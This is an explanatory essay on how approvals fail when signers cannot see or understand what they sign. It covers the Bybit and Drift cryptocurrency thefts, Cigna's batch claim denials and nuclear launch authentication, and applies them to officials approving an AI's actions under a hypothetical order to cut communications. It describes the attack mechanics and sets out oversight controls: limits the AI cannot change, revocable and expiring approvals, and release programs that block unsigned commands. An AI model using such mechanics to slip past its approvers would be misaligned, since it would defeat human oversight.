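On 21 February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. They got the approvals of the three or more people needed to move funds from the wallet. Unlike Citibank's approvers, who had misread an accurate screen, Bybit's signers were all using the same web page, which showed them a different transaction from the one they were signing.

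### What a digital signature covers

To make a digital signature, software computes a short fingerprint of the data, called a hash, and combines it with the signer's private key. Nobody can do this by hand, so the signer depends on software both to show her the data and to sign it. Soderstrom (2014) notes in *Self-Contained Digitally Signed Documents* that signatures apply to bits, while users see something at a higher level.

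A signed document can look different at different times even if no one has committed a crime. For example, a contract file containing a formula might show one price on Monday and another on Friday, although its data and signature stay the same.

Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen coined the phrase "what you see is what you sign" in 1998. Cryptomathic, the company Landrock founded, explains in *What is WYSIWYS?* that it means one can show that the text on the signer's screen is authentic and that she can sign only if nobody has tampered with it. This depends on the computer as well as the cryptography. Josang and Alfayyadh warn in *Robust WYSIWYS* that a compromised computer can make people liable for things they never agreed to or free them from agreements they made.

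An approval has three parts: the display the signer reads, the data they sign, and the effect when a machine carries out that data. A display gap occurs when a display doesn't match the data, as with the justice minister's false screen in the harbour example. An effect gap occurs when a display is accurate but the signer can't tell from it what will happen. Citibank had only an effect gap, while Bybit had both.

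### A routine transfer

Exchanges keep most of their customers' cryptocurrency in a "cold" wallet, whose keys stay offline, and a smaller amount in a connected wallet for daily withdrawals. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said in a livestream reported by the Spanish-language news site CriptoNoticias that the exchange topped up its connected wallet every two or three weeks. This time it planned to move about 13,000 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain.

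The cold wallet was a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain. It held the ether and carried out any instruction with three valid signatures. Bybit's staff prepared and approved these instructions on a web page run by Safe, a company that makes wallet software. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, North Korean hackers had broken into a Safe developer's computer and altered the page to deceive only Bybit.

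The page showed the signers their routine transfer but sent a different instruction to the devices that held their keys. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) explain in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* that this instruction replaced the program controlling the wallet with one the thieves had written. The instruction itself moved no money, but the new program gave the thieves control over withdrawals, and they then took 401,347 ether along with other tokens.

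Zhou signed last, after checking that the web address was Safe's official one. About half an hour later, Bybit's team received an alert that the wallet was empty. Nobody had stolen a key, and the signatures were valid for the instruction that the blockchain carried out.

Rivas and colleagues infer that the page restored the original details after each signature, so the next signer also saw a routine transfer. Safe's server was then storing signatures that did not match their transactions. Software can reliably detect such a mismatch, and the researchers confirmed that Safe's server now rejects it. They add that the thieves, who controlled the page, could have shown the later signers false details anyway.

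### What the hardware devices showed

Zhou signed with a Ledger hardware wallet, a small device that keeps the private key off the computer and has its own screen, which an altered web page cannot change. He said the screen showed a block of code and no clear destination, and that he had looked through the code but not in full detail.

Rivas and colleagues had to reconstruct what the signers' devices might have shown. Some hardware wallets show only the hash of a complicated transaction, a string of 64 characters that a reader can't interpret. Approving a transaction this way is called blind signing. Other devices list the transaction's fields, and a signer using one would have seen an unfamiliar destination address and an operation field that read 1 instead of 0.

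A 0 stands for an ordinary call, such as a payment, and a 1 stands for a "delegate call", which runs another program's code with the wallet's powers. The security firm Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025) argues that most users would find a change from 0 to 1 nearly impossible to spot among fields of code. The instruction also called a function named "transfer", although the function changed which program controlled the wallet. Even a signer who knew what a 1 meant might have approved the transaction, because Bybit had made a legitimate delegate call on 14 January to move a different token.

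| Display | What it showed | Matched the signed data? | Made the effect clear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe's web page | A routine transfer | No | No, it showed a false effect |
| Hardware wallet | A hash, or fields of code | Yes | No |

The signing device displayed the real transaction, but in a form signers could not read. A signer who wanted to know what was happening therefore had a strong reason to believe the web page, which was readable but false.

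Commentators disagree about how much blame the signers deserve. Andrew Fierman of Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, says in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* that they signed blindly without verifying the full details on the device. That criticism is fair for any signer whose device listed the fields, because they could have compared the destination with the connected wallet's address, character by character, without understanding any code. A signer whose device showed only a hash would have needed something to compare the hash with.

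Zhou examined the web page and would presumably have refused to sign if it had named the wrong wallet, so he was not simply rubber-stamping. But he could not read the code on the device, so nothing in it could have led him to refuse, and checking the device was a formality. CriptoNoticias suggests that he may have trusted the multi-signature process. If so, he was relying on colleagues who had seen the same false page.

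### More signers on the same page

Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* reports that all the signers used Safe's web page, though it infers some other details of Bybit's practices from outside the company. A fourth or a tenth signer would therefore have seen the same routine transfer. Hiding earlier approvals from later signers, as in blinded review, would not have helped either, because each signer would still have seen that transfer instead of the one they were signing.

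Extra signers would still have helped somewhat, since each would have had another hardware wallet to look at, but giving one signer a better view of the transaction can help more than adding seven people. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each signer has a 5 per cent chance of noticing from the device that something is wrong, and one objection stops the transfer. Three signers would stop it 14 per cent of the time, and ten would stop it 40 per cent. If one of the original three used a separate computer to decode the transaction and caught the change nine times in ten, those three would stop it 91 per cent of the time.

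Checking a transaction in two programs may not be enough if both depend on the same compromised computer. In an earlier theft from Radiant Capital, a cryptocurrency lender, developers checked the transaction on Safe's page and in a simulation service that predicts a transaction's results, and it looked normal in both. According to the research firm Four Pillars, malware on a developer's machine intercepted the data, and the hardware wallet received an instruction to hand over control of Radiant's contracts.

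### A separate device with separate software

Trail of Bits recommends running a verification program on a separate, secure workstation. The program decodes the transaction into its parts and computes its hash. The signer then compares this hash byte by byte with the one shown on the hardware wallet.

This check would have exposed the Bybit theft whichever version of the transaction the separate computer received. If it had received the details of the intended transfer, its hash would have differed from the one on the hardware wallet. If it had received the altered instruction, the hashes would have matched, but the decoded text would have shown a delegate call to an unfamiliar address. Comparing the hashes shows whether the wallet is signing the transaction that the computer decoded, but someone still has to read the decoded text to find out what that transaction does.

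The two computers need to be independent, because if both download their software from the same compromised supplier, they can display the same false information. The signer also has to know the intended destination from a source other than the web page.

Checking a transaction across several devices takes several minutes, which Trail of Bits considers unrealistic for ordinary users. That is little time for a company like Bybit, which made this transfer only once every two or three weeks from a wallet holding about $1.5 billion.

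Ledger sells a version for companies, described in its *Learning From The Bybit/Safe Attack* (2025). Each approver has a separate device with its own screen, and a central hardware module interprets the request and sends the details to every device over a secure channel. The module also enforces the quorum and can restrict payments to approved addresses. Ledger claims that a similar attack would be impossible in this system, but it has a commercial interest in that claim, and Zhou signed with a Ledger device. The restricted addresses and readable details are improvements, but an error in how the module interprets a request would reach every approver.

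### Reducing what a signature can do

Bybit could also have made the dangerous instruction impossible to approve. Rivas and colleagues point out that the exchange needed only ordinary transfers, while its wallet could run almost any code. A simpler wallet would have given the thieves fewer options and made the signers' screens easier to read. Trail of Bits suggests disabling delegate calls, or making each signature valid only for one specified program. These restrictions reduce flexibility, but signers no longer have to recognise the most dangerous kind of request.

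The Wilson Center suggests delaying large withdrawals. A delay could have helped at Bybit. *The Bybit Incident* (Barda, Ziakin and Vanunu, 2025) reports that a monitoring system run by the security firm Check Point flagged the transaction as an attack in real time, but the transaction had already gone through. However, a rule based only on the amount withdrawn would have missed the instruction that Bybit's signers approved, because that instruction moved no money. Once the thieves controlled the wallet's program, they could also have ignored any delay written into it. The delay would therefore have had to cover changes of control as well as payments.

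A preview of the amount leaving, which might have prevented Citibank's mistaken payment, would have shown zero for that instruction. That should have seemed odd to a signer expecting 13,000 ether to leave, but it would have reassured one who was checking only for unusually large amounts.

### Clear signing

Many Ethereum developers hope to replace blind signing with clear signing, in which the wallet describes a transaction in words before the user approves it. Ledger proposed a common format, ERC-7730, in February 2024 and has since handed its governance to the Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports the blockchain's development. The foundation announced the standard's launch on 12 May 2026. Bruikman (2026), in *Clear Signing*, names "What You See Is What You Sign" as the goal, which includes a description that people can understand. Cryptomathic's definition of the phrase was mainly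 about tampering.

Most transactions don't contain enough data for a wallet to show what they mean. A field containing 500000000000000000 might be an amount, but the wallet needs the currency and the number of decimal places to display it correctly. ERC-7730 puts this information in a file called a descriptor. With the right descriptor, a hardware wallet can show that the user is swapping 0.5 ether for at least 800 USDC, a digital token tied to the dollar. Each descriptor lists the contracts it applies to, and the wallet must check that the transaction matches before using the descriptor. Because the file is separate from the contract, developers can add descriptors for contracts that are already running.

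On 7 May 2026, Four Pillars counted 346 descriptors across 44 projects, including Safe and several large trading and lending services. These covered only a small fraction of the contracts in active use. By August, Sourcify's *Introduction to ERC-7730* listed working implementations from the hardware wallet makers Ledger and Trezor and the software wallet Ambire. Sourcify, which verifies the source code of contracts and helps develop the standard, was still asking other wallet makers what was keeping them from implementing it, and suggested possible reasons, including distrust of the registry of descriptors, security worries and small screens. The standard was still marked as a draft in late 2026.

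The fallback to blind signing is a weakness because people who are used to approving unreadable code when no description exists may not treat a missing description as a warning. In *EIP-7730*, the developers' discussion thread about the standard, one contributor expects users to continue to sign blind at times for many years, until descriptors cover almost every contract they use.

A hardware wallet able to decode Safe's own instructions could have warned Bybit's signers that the Safe wallet was about to run unknown code with its full powers. A signer expecting a routine payment would have had good reason to refuse. Four Pillars argues that clear signing could have stopped the theft if the hardware wallet had shown that the transaction was meant to replace the contract's logic. This is less plausible, because the thieves wrote the program that the signers were authorizing and had no reason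 to describe it honestly.

### Who writes the descriptions and who vouches for them

In *ERC-7730*, Castillo, Rein and colleagues (2024) expect application developers to write the descriptors, because developers know best what their contracts do. But a signer may need protection from those same developers' mistakes or dishonesty. Anyone can submit a descriptor file to the registry hosted by the Ethereum Foundation. Automated tests check the file's format and compare it with the contract's published interface, and maintainers screen it for signs of malice. *Add clear signing to your protocol with ERC-7730*, a guide for developers, warns that inclusion in the registry "does not imply audit or endorsement".

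A separate standard, ERC-8176, lets auditors publish a signed statement that a descriptor is accurate. Each wallet decides which auditors to trust. Sourcify reports that the security firm Cyfrin has published a first round of these statements. Four Pillars found no dedicated payment for the work and doubts that volunteers can keep up as the number of descriptors grows.

False descriptions would be especially dangerous for a quorum because one bad descriptor file can mislead every signer who relies on it, even if they all use different devices. Castillo and colleagues say that anyone running a registry must assume attackers will target it, and they recommend a public history of changes and approval by several parties. A critic in the EIP-7730 thread calls central registries "honeypots" for attackers who want to deceive users on a massive scale. That objection doesn't make blind signing any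 better, but it does suggest that at least one member of a quorum should use a description produced and checked by different people.

### What remains unreadable

Sourcify estimates that ERC-7730 can handle perhaps 99 per cent of cases but says it is "not a silver bullet". The cases it can't handle may include some of the most complicated and expensive transactions.

A signer can understand every step of a transaction without knowing what the steps will do together. A contributor to *EIP-7730* describes a user who permits a trading program to spend an unlimited number of tokens, swaps 100 of them and then cancels the permission. If the blockchain treats the steps as one unit, the user can spend no more than 100 tokens. If it runs them separately and the swap fails, the unlimited permission may remain in place. The signer might not know which of these versions she was approving.

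Descriptors mostly explain the information sent to a program. The same contributor points out that what happens also depends on the program's code, which users cannot truly understand. Many contracts let their owners replace the code while keeping the same address, so someone has to keep the descriptors up to date.

Simulation runs the transaction in advance and shows which balances would change. But Four Pillars explains that attackers can alter the contract's state between the simulation and the real transaction, so a transaction that looks harmless in the preview can still steal funds. The contributor therefore proposes showing the expected outcome on the hardware wallet and having software compare it with the actual outcome after the transaction runs, cancelling the transaction if the two differ. The signer would then be approving a limit that the system enforces, which is safer than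 relying on a prediction.

### Orders written in ordinary language

The display gap is much the same for AI commands. If all five harbour officials read the order on tablets connected to the same ministry server, anyone who controls the server can show them one order and have them sign another. At least one official should have a device, from a different supplier, that reads the order directly from the data to be signed.

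The effect gap is harder to close. Everyone can read "cut all communications in the harbour district for twelve hours" without a descriptor to translate it. But the words don't settle whether communications include ambulance radios, or exactly where the district ends, so signing the order leaves those choices to the AI. Software can run a smart contract in advance because the contract does the same thing every time it receives the same input in the same circumstances, but an AI may shut down different masts on two attempts, or interpret the order differently after an update.

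The officials could instead sign the detailed instruction that the AI prepares, covering 140 masts, two exchanges and the radio bands. Its commands to network equipment have fairly fixed meanings, so something like an ERC-7730 descriptor could turn them into a readable list of sites and times. The program that releases the order could then block any command the officials had not signed. The AI would still choose the sites, but the officials would see its choices before they took effect.

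Attackers can also exploit readable text. Castillo and colleagues describe a token whose name contains the words "to vitalik.eth", which makes the sentence a wallet generates appear to name a different recipient. Similarly, someone could register an exchange as "Exchange 2 (test only)", and an official reading the list might think that switching it off would have no effect. The device should show names supplied by outsiders separately from its own description of the action.

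Even with a perfect list of sites, the officials would not know much of the effect. A network simulation could estimate how many phones would lose service, but not whether the armed group would switch to radios or whether residents would panic. If the AI has to adapt during the operation, it cannot list every command beforehand, but the officials could approve limits instead, such as no sites outside the district, no emergency bands and full restoration after twelve hours. The release program could enforce those limits without predicting what the AI would do, though someone would still have to draw the district's boundary and identify the emergency bands correctly.

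## Drift and Cigna: approvals given in advance and in bulk

If the harbour officials approve limits and leave the AI to choose commands within them, they permit actions that nobody has proposed yet, and their approval stays in force after they stop checking. The scope of an approval is which actions it permits, how many, for how long, under what conditions, and who may trigger them.

Per-action consent is the narrowest kind. The signer approves one known action, and it happens straight away. Batch approval covers many actions with one signature. Standing pre-authorization lets somebody act on an approval days or months later, often without asking again. An "always allow" setting in software is an everyday example.

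Drift, a cryptocurrency exchange, lost about $285 million in April 2026 to thieves who used signatures they had collected beforehand. At the American health insurer Cigna, doctors reportedly signed hundreds of thousands of denials in batches.

### Signatures that did not lapse

Drift ran on the Solana blockchain. A five-person Security Council controlled its settings, and any two members could authorize a change. The change then took effect at once, according to *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026), an analysis by the blockchain security firm BlockSec.

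A Solana transaction normally includes a blockhash, the fingerprint of a recent block of transactions, and the network rejects the transaction once that block is too old. The limit is roughly 90 seconds according to Mondaq's legal summary, *Drift Protocol Exploit*, and about a minute according to the analyst c4lvin (2026) in *Reflections on the Drift Protocol Exploit*. If someone signs a bad transaction by mistake and nobody submits it in that time, the signature becomes useless.

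Some people need longer, for example because they sign on a computer that is never online. For them, Solana offers the durable nonce, a value stored in a special account that replaces the blockhash. The transaction stays valid until that value changes. Carrying out the transaction changes the value, so nobody can carry it out twice. Only whoever controls the account can change the value early, so other signers can't withdraw their approval if they have second thoughts.

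On 23 March 2026, four of these accounts appeared, two linked to members of Drift's council and two belonging to the thieves. BlockSec infers that at least two members had already signed by then, and the thieves needed only two signatures.

Four days later Drift replaced a council member as planned, which happened to void the signatures the thieves had collected. But the signers could still be misled in the same way. By 30 March there was a new account linked to a member of the new council, and the thieves again had two of the five signers. BlockSec suggests that the handover may have helped them, since council members expect unusual administrative requests at such a time. *Drift Protocol*, a report by the insurer Nexus Mutual, adds that Drift removed its delay on administrative actions on 27 March, the same day it changed the council.

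On 1 April Drift made a routine test withdrawal. About a minute later the thieves submitted two transactions that council members had signed in advance. The first proposed a new administrator and recorded one approval, and the second added the other approval and made the change. The council's other three members had no chance to object.

### Two mistakes on different days

Expiry matters more when several people must sign than when one does, because a thief must mislead two people at nearly the same time if signatures expire within minutes. If signatures stay valid, he can mislead one person this week and another the week after, and keep both signatures until he wants to use them.

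Suppose each of five signers has a 1 per cent chance each day of being tricked into signing a bad request, independently of the others. The table shows the chance that a thief collects enough signatures at some point in 30 days.

| Approvals needed | Signatures lapse each day | Signatures last all month |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 3% | 39% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.03% | 11% |

Nexus Mutual points out that a three-of-five rule would have forced the Drift thieves to compromise one more signer. That would have helped, but in this example keeping two signatures and making them expire protects better than adding a third without an expiry.

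The invented figures somewhat overstate the benefit of expiry, because a thief who knows the deadline will try to mislead both signers on the same day, and their errors will then no longer be independent. The Drift thieves needed only three days to regain access to two signers after the council changed, so a short deadline might have slowed them but not stopped them.

### How the signers were misled

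Protos' *Inside the $280M Drift hack* reported the day after the theft that Drift had found no bug in its own programs and no evidence that anyone had stolen the secret phrases from which a private key can be rebuilt. Drift said that social engineering, the manipulation of people, had probably played a part. Investigators broadly agree on who did it. A June update from Drift (2026) said that the forensic firm Mandiant attributes the theft to a North Korean group it tracks as UNC6862. Drift had earlier named UNC4736, another group with links to North Korea.

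The preparation took months. According to Mondaq, people posing as a trading firm began meeting Drift's staff in the autumn of 2025. They went to conferences, joined working sessions, helped fix small problems and deposited more than $1 million of their own money. The Record reports that Drift identified two ways its contributors may have been compromised. One contributor copied a code repository from the supposed firm, and the firm urged another to install a test app.

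What happened at signing is less certain. Drift described "transaction misrepresentation", and c4lvin concludes from this that the signers most likely did not fully understand what they were signing. BlockSec refers to phishing or misleading requests. But Nexus Mutual describes malware reaching privileged keys, and says that separate signing devices would have isolated it. In an early Fortune report, *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million*, Garcia (2026) said that the theft was not exactly social engineering. That is hard to reconcile with Drift's statement or with Garcia's own description of thieves who duped the council.

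The signers may have read an accurate request and misunderstood its effect, as at Citibank. Malware may instead have shown them a false request, as a falsified page did at Bybit, or used their keys without their making any decision. Teaching signers to read more carefully would help only in the first case. A clean, separate device could help in all three if it displayed the request in a form they could understand.

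Drift's plans for reopening cover all of these. Signers must use dedicated devices and have the content of each transaction independently verified outside the usual signing screen. Drift also said it would disable durable nonces for every signer, which would restore the short deadline whichever explanation is right.

### An approval that removed the limits

The council members had formally approved only the appointment of a new administrator. But that administrator could change nearly all of Drift's safeguards, so in effect the members had also approved whatever the thieves did next.

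The attackers had already created a token called CarbonVote and traded it among themselves to give it a price history near $1. According to c4lvin, the pool of money behind that price held about $500. Once in control, they listed the token as collateral, gave it the maximum weight and assigned it a price feed they controlled. In the same transaction, they raised the withdrawal limits on Drift's major markets to around 500 trillion. They then borrowed real assets against the worthless token in 31 withdrawals over about 12 minutes.

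The withdrawal limits would have slowed the theft if the new administrator had not been able to lift them. A limit does not constrain an approval that includes the power to raise that limit. c4lvin suggests a fixed upper bound on a new token's weight, or a separate delay before anyone can change the weights.

BlockSec's early figure for the loss was $285.3 million, based on the thieves' main withdrawal account. In its later recovery plan, Drift (2026) put the total at $295.4 million. The plan also adds a mandatory delay before sensitive changes and monitoring to alert people while they can still intervene.

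A delay gives other people time to object before the action happens, and an expiry date stops anyone from using the approval long after the signer gave it. An approval can have both. For example, a change might go ahead no sooner than 24 hours and no later than 48 hours after the council receives the proposal. Both periods have to start when everyone can see the proposal. The Drift thieves appear to have had the signatures for more than a day before they used them, so a 24-hour delay counted from signing would have ended before the other members knew about the proposal.

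### Fifty denials at a time

Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how Cigna met this requirement for certain cheap tests and treatments. Cigna kept a list, known as PXDX, of the procedures it considered acceptable for each diagnosis. Software picked out claims that did not match the list. Cigna's doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, according to former employees. "We literally click and submit," said one former Cigna doctor, who estimated that 50 claims took ten seconds.

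According to internal documents, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims by this method in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to roughly 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, it would have taken 25,000 hours. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed.

The speed of batch signing also changed which claims Cigna denied. An ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, because a nurse screened the claim and a medical director reviewed it, so it was often cheaper to pay a small bill. Batch signing removed that cost. In 2014 Cigna considered adding to the list a test for nerve damage that it had been paying for without review. It added the test after a company presentation estimated that the change would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about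 $2.4 million.

The effort of reviewing claims had limited denials, though nobody had designed it to. It could also limit what an AI asks officials to approve. The AI or the people directing it will have reason to ask only for what they need if officials have to spend an hour on each request, but can ask for far more if approval takes only a click.

### Cigna's answer and the lawsuit

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it built the system to pay for some routine screenings faster, by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes. It also said it was "incorrect" that the process let its doctors reject claims without examining them. It added that the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the numbers.

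Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, disputed that explanation because Cigna had been paying these claims before the system existed. Alan Muney, the former pediatrician who developed PXDX, told ProPublica that neither doctors nor nurses reviewed those claims. He defended the method by saying that the list was meant to block care Cigna thought unnecessary or harmful, and that having a doctor examine every claim would have added to the cost of medicine.

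Two Cigna members, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, sued the company in federal court in California. Their complaint, as The Hospitalist describes it, alleges that Cigna broke state rules requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim. The complaint uses the same 1.2-second average and closely follows ProPublica's description of doctors who never open a file, so it adds little independent evidence of what the doctors did.

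The numbers also don't show how many denials were wrong. A mismatch between a diagnosis and a test may well be a good reason not to pay. It is unclear how many claims the system approved.

### What the doctor's signature added

If the former employees are right, the doctors were rubber-stamping, because they never saw anything that could have led them to refuse. Their employer also sent them a monthly scorecard showing how many PXDX cases they had cleared.

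Someone at Cigna decided which tests to pay for when the company wrote the list. A doctor could study the evidence on the nerve test, decide which conditions justify it and sign the resulting rule, making one careful judgment that covers thousands of claims. The doctors who signed the individual letters afterwards added no judgment, but they told each patient that a doctor had found their test unnecessary.

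A rule also has to suit the cases it covers. Medicare and Medicaid, the government's health programmes, automatically block payment for wrongly coded claims but do not reject claims on medical grounds in this way. Coding errors are similar enough for one rule to cover, whereas patients with the same code can differ in ways that matter. Former Cigna doctors complained that the claims sent for denial lacked even basic information about the patient.

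Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, received one of these denials for a $350 blood test that had confirmed he lacked vitamin D. When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although a deficiency is usually documented by testing for it. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid. Few patients get that far. Cigna estimated that only 5 per cent of people would appeal a PXDX denial.

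### When one careful reading is better

Even after Drift and Cigna, approving a whole plan at once can be better than approving each action separately. People have limited attention, and approval fatigue sets in when requests keep arriving. An official with one hour to review a plan of 100 steps can spend the hour on the whole plan or 36 seconds on each step. Reading the whole plan also shows the official how the steps combine.

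Pre-authorization also lets people decide while they are calm. A ministry that settles its plan a week early can consult engineers and lawyers, which is hard for officials woken at three in the morning.

The main cost is that the reader cannot catch faults that do not exist yet. Suppose a careful reading catches a share q of the faults already in the plan, a hurried reading of each step catches a share h of all faults, and a share d of all faults arises only after the approval. The careful reading catches more when

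q(1 − d) > h.

If q is 60 per cent and h is 10 per cent, one careful reading is better unless more than five in six of the faults arise later. That is unlikely for a plan that the AI will carry out this afternoon, but quite possible for a permission that lasts a year.

The formula assumes that each fault shows up in only one step. If the same fault appears in all 100 steps, the official gets 100 chances to spot it, but those chances help less than they seem to, because somebody who has accepted an odd entry 20 times will probably accept it again.

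The official also needs a detailed plan to read, such as the list of sites, and the release program has to restrict the AI to that plan. Otherwise the AI could take actions the official didn't review.

A signer approving a batch needs to know whether the items are alike in the ways that matter, and can partly test this by reading a random sample. If 5 per cent of the items in a very large batch are wrong, a random sample of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one mistake. Reading 60 items at five minutes each would take five hours, and could have shown Cigna whether its list was causing it to deny claims it should pay.

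Random sampling is a poor way to find one disastrous item. An official who picks 14 of the harbour order's 142 sites at random has only about a 10 per cent chance of reading the entry for the exchange that carries the election results. Sorting the list by how serious the consequences would be, and reading the exchanges first, is better.

### Limits for the harbour order

Suppose the president asks the five officials for standing permission for the AI to cut communications in the harbour district for twelve hours if the armed group attacks at any time in the next 30 days. The officials have a week to study the plan instead of an hour, which gives the head of the emergency services time to exclude the ambulance band from the shutdown and gives somebody time to ask the electoral commission when it will count the votes.

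The most dangerous gap in the request is that the word "if" leaves open who decides whether an attack has begun. If the AI decides, it makes the decision that the officials were supposed to make. The officials could split their approval in two. They would study and sign the plan now, and before carrying it out the AI would have to ask three of them whether the attack had really begun and whether anything in the plan was out of date. They could answer quickly because they would already know the plan.

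The permission's 30-day limit is a round number with no connection to the district. If there is a 2 per cent chance each day that something important changes, the facts behind the approval have an 87 per cent chance of still holding after a week, but only 55 per cent after 30 days. A known event makes a better deadline. If counting starts on day 20, the permission should end on day 19, and the officials can then consider a new one that leaves out the exchange.

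The twelve-hour cap needs to apply to total outage time. Otherwise the AI could restore service for a minute and begin another twelve hours. The release program should also count outages under other orders, such as a mast down for maintenance, because the people in the district lose service whatever the reason. The permission must not include any power to change the cap, the list of sites or the release program itself, which is the kind of power Drift's council members signed away.

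The officials can write down the facts they relied on, such as the site list, the date of the count and the route the ambulances use. If one of these changes, the program suspends the permission and requests a new approval. Replacing one of the five officials should also void the existing signatures, as it did at Drift, and the new panel should review the plan from the beginning rather than treat re-approval as paperwork. The list should stay short, because if every small change requires a new approval, the officials are back to reading a stream of requests.

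A program can detect only the changes it was written to detect, so an official who learns something unexpected needs a way to stop the order directly.

Each official should be able to withdraw a signature without the requester's help. Drift's signers could not count on being able to do this. If three officials have signed and one withdraws, the order no longer has enough approvals, and the AI would need to persuade one of the two who had not signed. If an official withdraws after the outage has begun, the program should restore service.

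Cutting communications under the harbour order might also cut off the officials who want to revoke it. They could set the outage to end every four hours unless three of them renew it, which would take at most two renewals in twelve hours. If the officials then lost contact, the phones would come back. That might help the attackers if the attack was still going on, so the officials have to decide beforehand whether it would be worse to restore the phones too early or leave them off too long.

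Revoking permission cannot undo harm already done, such as an ambulance call that failed to get through an hour earlier. At Drift, the money was gone about 12 minutes after the withdrawals began. If the plan includes a step that nobody can undo, such as wiping the equipment at an exchange, the officials should leave that step out of the standing permission and make the AI request separate approval just before taking it.

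## Nuclear launch crews: checking that an order is authentic, not that it is lawful

Lawyers review American nuclear war plans long before a president might use one. Like officials approving the harbour shutdown in advance, they judge a plan without knowing what the circumstances will be. If the president orders a strike, the launch officers receive a short coded message, check that it is genuine, and turn their keys.

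The chief of staff in the harbour example similarly treats his signature as confirmation that the order came from the president. Launch crews have good reasons to check only that an order is authentic, but most of those reasons do not apply to him.

### From the president to the launch crew

Much of the procedure is secret. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), written for the Federation of American Scientists, gives a public account based on documents and interviews with former officials. The Congressional Research Service gives a shorter one.

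The system's designers planned for a surprise Soviet attack. Satellites would detect the missiles, and officers would bring the president into a conference with his military leaders, who would describe the attack and explain his options. He might have less than ten minutes to decide. He could pick a prepared plan, ask for a new one if there was time, or wait, and he would not need anyone's agreement.

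To order a strike, the president would first identify himself with a code from a plastic card nicknamed the "biscuit". The Pentagon's command centre would then turn his choice into an encrypted message of about 150 characters. It would contain the plan, the launch time, codes to prove the message was genuine and codes to unlock the missiles.

Crews would receive the message within seconds. On land, the two officers in each crew would open a locked safe, take out a sealed card and compare its codes with those in the message. If the codes matched, they would aim the missiles by entering the plan's number into a computer, unlock the missiles, and turn their keys together at the set time.

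| Step | Who checks | What they check |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing a plan | Planners and military lawyers | Whether it complies with the law of war |
| Choosing a strike | The president and any advisers he consults | Whether to attack, and how |
| Taking the order | Senior officers at the command centre | Whether the caller is the president; they can also question the order's legality |
| Receiving the message | The two officers in each launch crew | Whether its codes match the sealed card |
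| Turning the keys | The same two officers | Nothing further |

Land-based missiles could launch two minutes after the crews received the order. Submarines would need about 15 minutes to launch theirs, and doing so reportedly takes four officers. Nobody can recall either kind of missile after launch.

Comparing codes is a matching task, and people tend to do better at matching than at analysis, as in the rail-control experiment. A match gives the crew strong evidence that the order is authentic, but no information about why the president gave it.

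### What the second key is for

The Air Force's two-person rule exists to stop one person from launching a nuclear weapon by accident or out of malice. Senator Tom Udall described the rule at a 2017 hearing, recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019), and noted that the president is the only exception. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* explains that past reforms aimed to prevent unauthorized launches, while current proposals aim to prevent an unwise first strike. A second key does little to prevent an unwise strike, because both officers get the same message.

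The land-based missiles also have a quorum. Five crews control a squadron of 50 missiles, and votes from any two are enough to launch them. Knight-Boyle points out that the launch would go ahead even if six officers refused, which is true if the six make up three whole crews. But four officers could block it if each belonged to a different crew, because both members of a crew have to turn their keys.

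Suppose each officer would refuse a particular order with probability r, independently of the others. A crew votes to launch with probability p = (1 − r)², and the chance that at least two of the five crews do so is

1 − (1 − p)⁵ − 5p(1 − p)⁴.

The missiles still launch 94 per cent of the time if one officer in five would refuse, and 37 per cent of the time if half would. Officers who wanted to launch without permission would need two complete crews and the unlocking codes that normally arrive with the order. A few officers would therefore struggle either to start a launch or to stop one. In the harbour quorum, three officials can release the order and three can block it, so refusal has more effect.

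Launch officers would also have very little basis for refusing an order. According to Knight-Boyle, they would not know why the president had given it, or even whether the United States was under attack. General Robert Kehler, who commanded the country's nuclear forces from 2011 to 2013, spent much of his early career in a missile launch centre. He told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that while working there he had no way to know whether his target was legal and relied on people above him to make sure.

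This resembles the hardware wallets at Bybit, which displayed the real instruction in a form that did not reveal its effect. But the military accepts this gap on purpose. Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon official who testified beside Kehler, said the system is designed to spare a 23-year-old lieutenant from making such a grave decision.

### Major Hering's question

In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to join a launch crew, asked his instructor how he could know that an order to launch his missiles came from a sane president. According to Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn’t Sane?*, Hering had assumed that some check would prevent one man from ordering a launch on a whim.

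Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) reports that the Air Force's reliability rules were supposed to weed out trainees who asked questions. The Air Force took Hering off missile training and, after a board of inquiry, discharged him in 1975. He was probably not the only one with doubts. A lieutenant colonel testified in the case of another officer, discharged in 1981, that concerns about using nuclear weapons were common among people in missile training (U.S. Claims Court, 1989).

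Hering's question also troubled people far above him. In 1974 James Schlesinger, President Nixon's defense secretary, was so worried by Nixon's behaviour that he told officers to seek approval from him or Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, if Nixon ordered a launch. Near the end of Donald Trump's first term, General Mark Milley, the country's most senior officer, asked officers to call him about any such order. Both men were trying to add an informal second signer. As Knight-Boyle notes, officers in the launch chain would not have been obliged to follow either instruction, and Schlesinger and Milley may have had little legal power to act if consulted.

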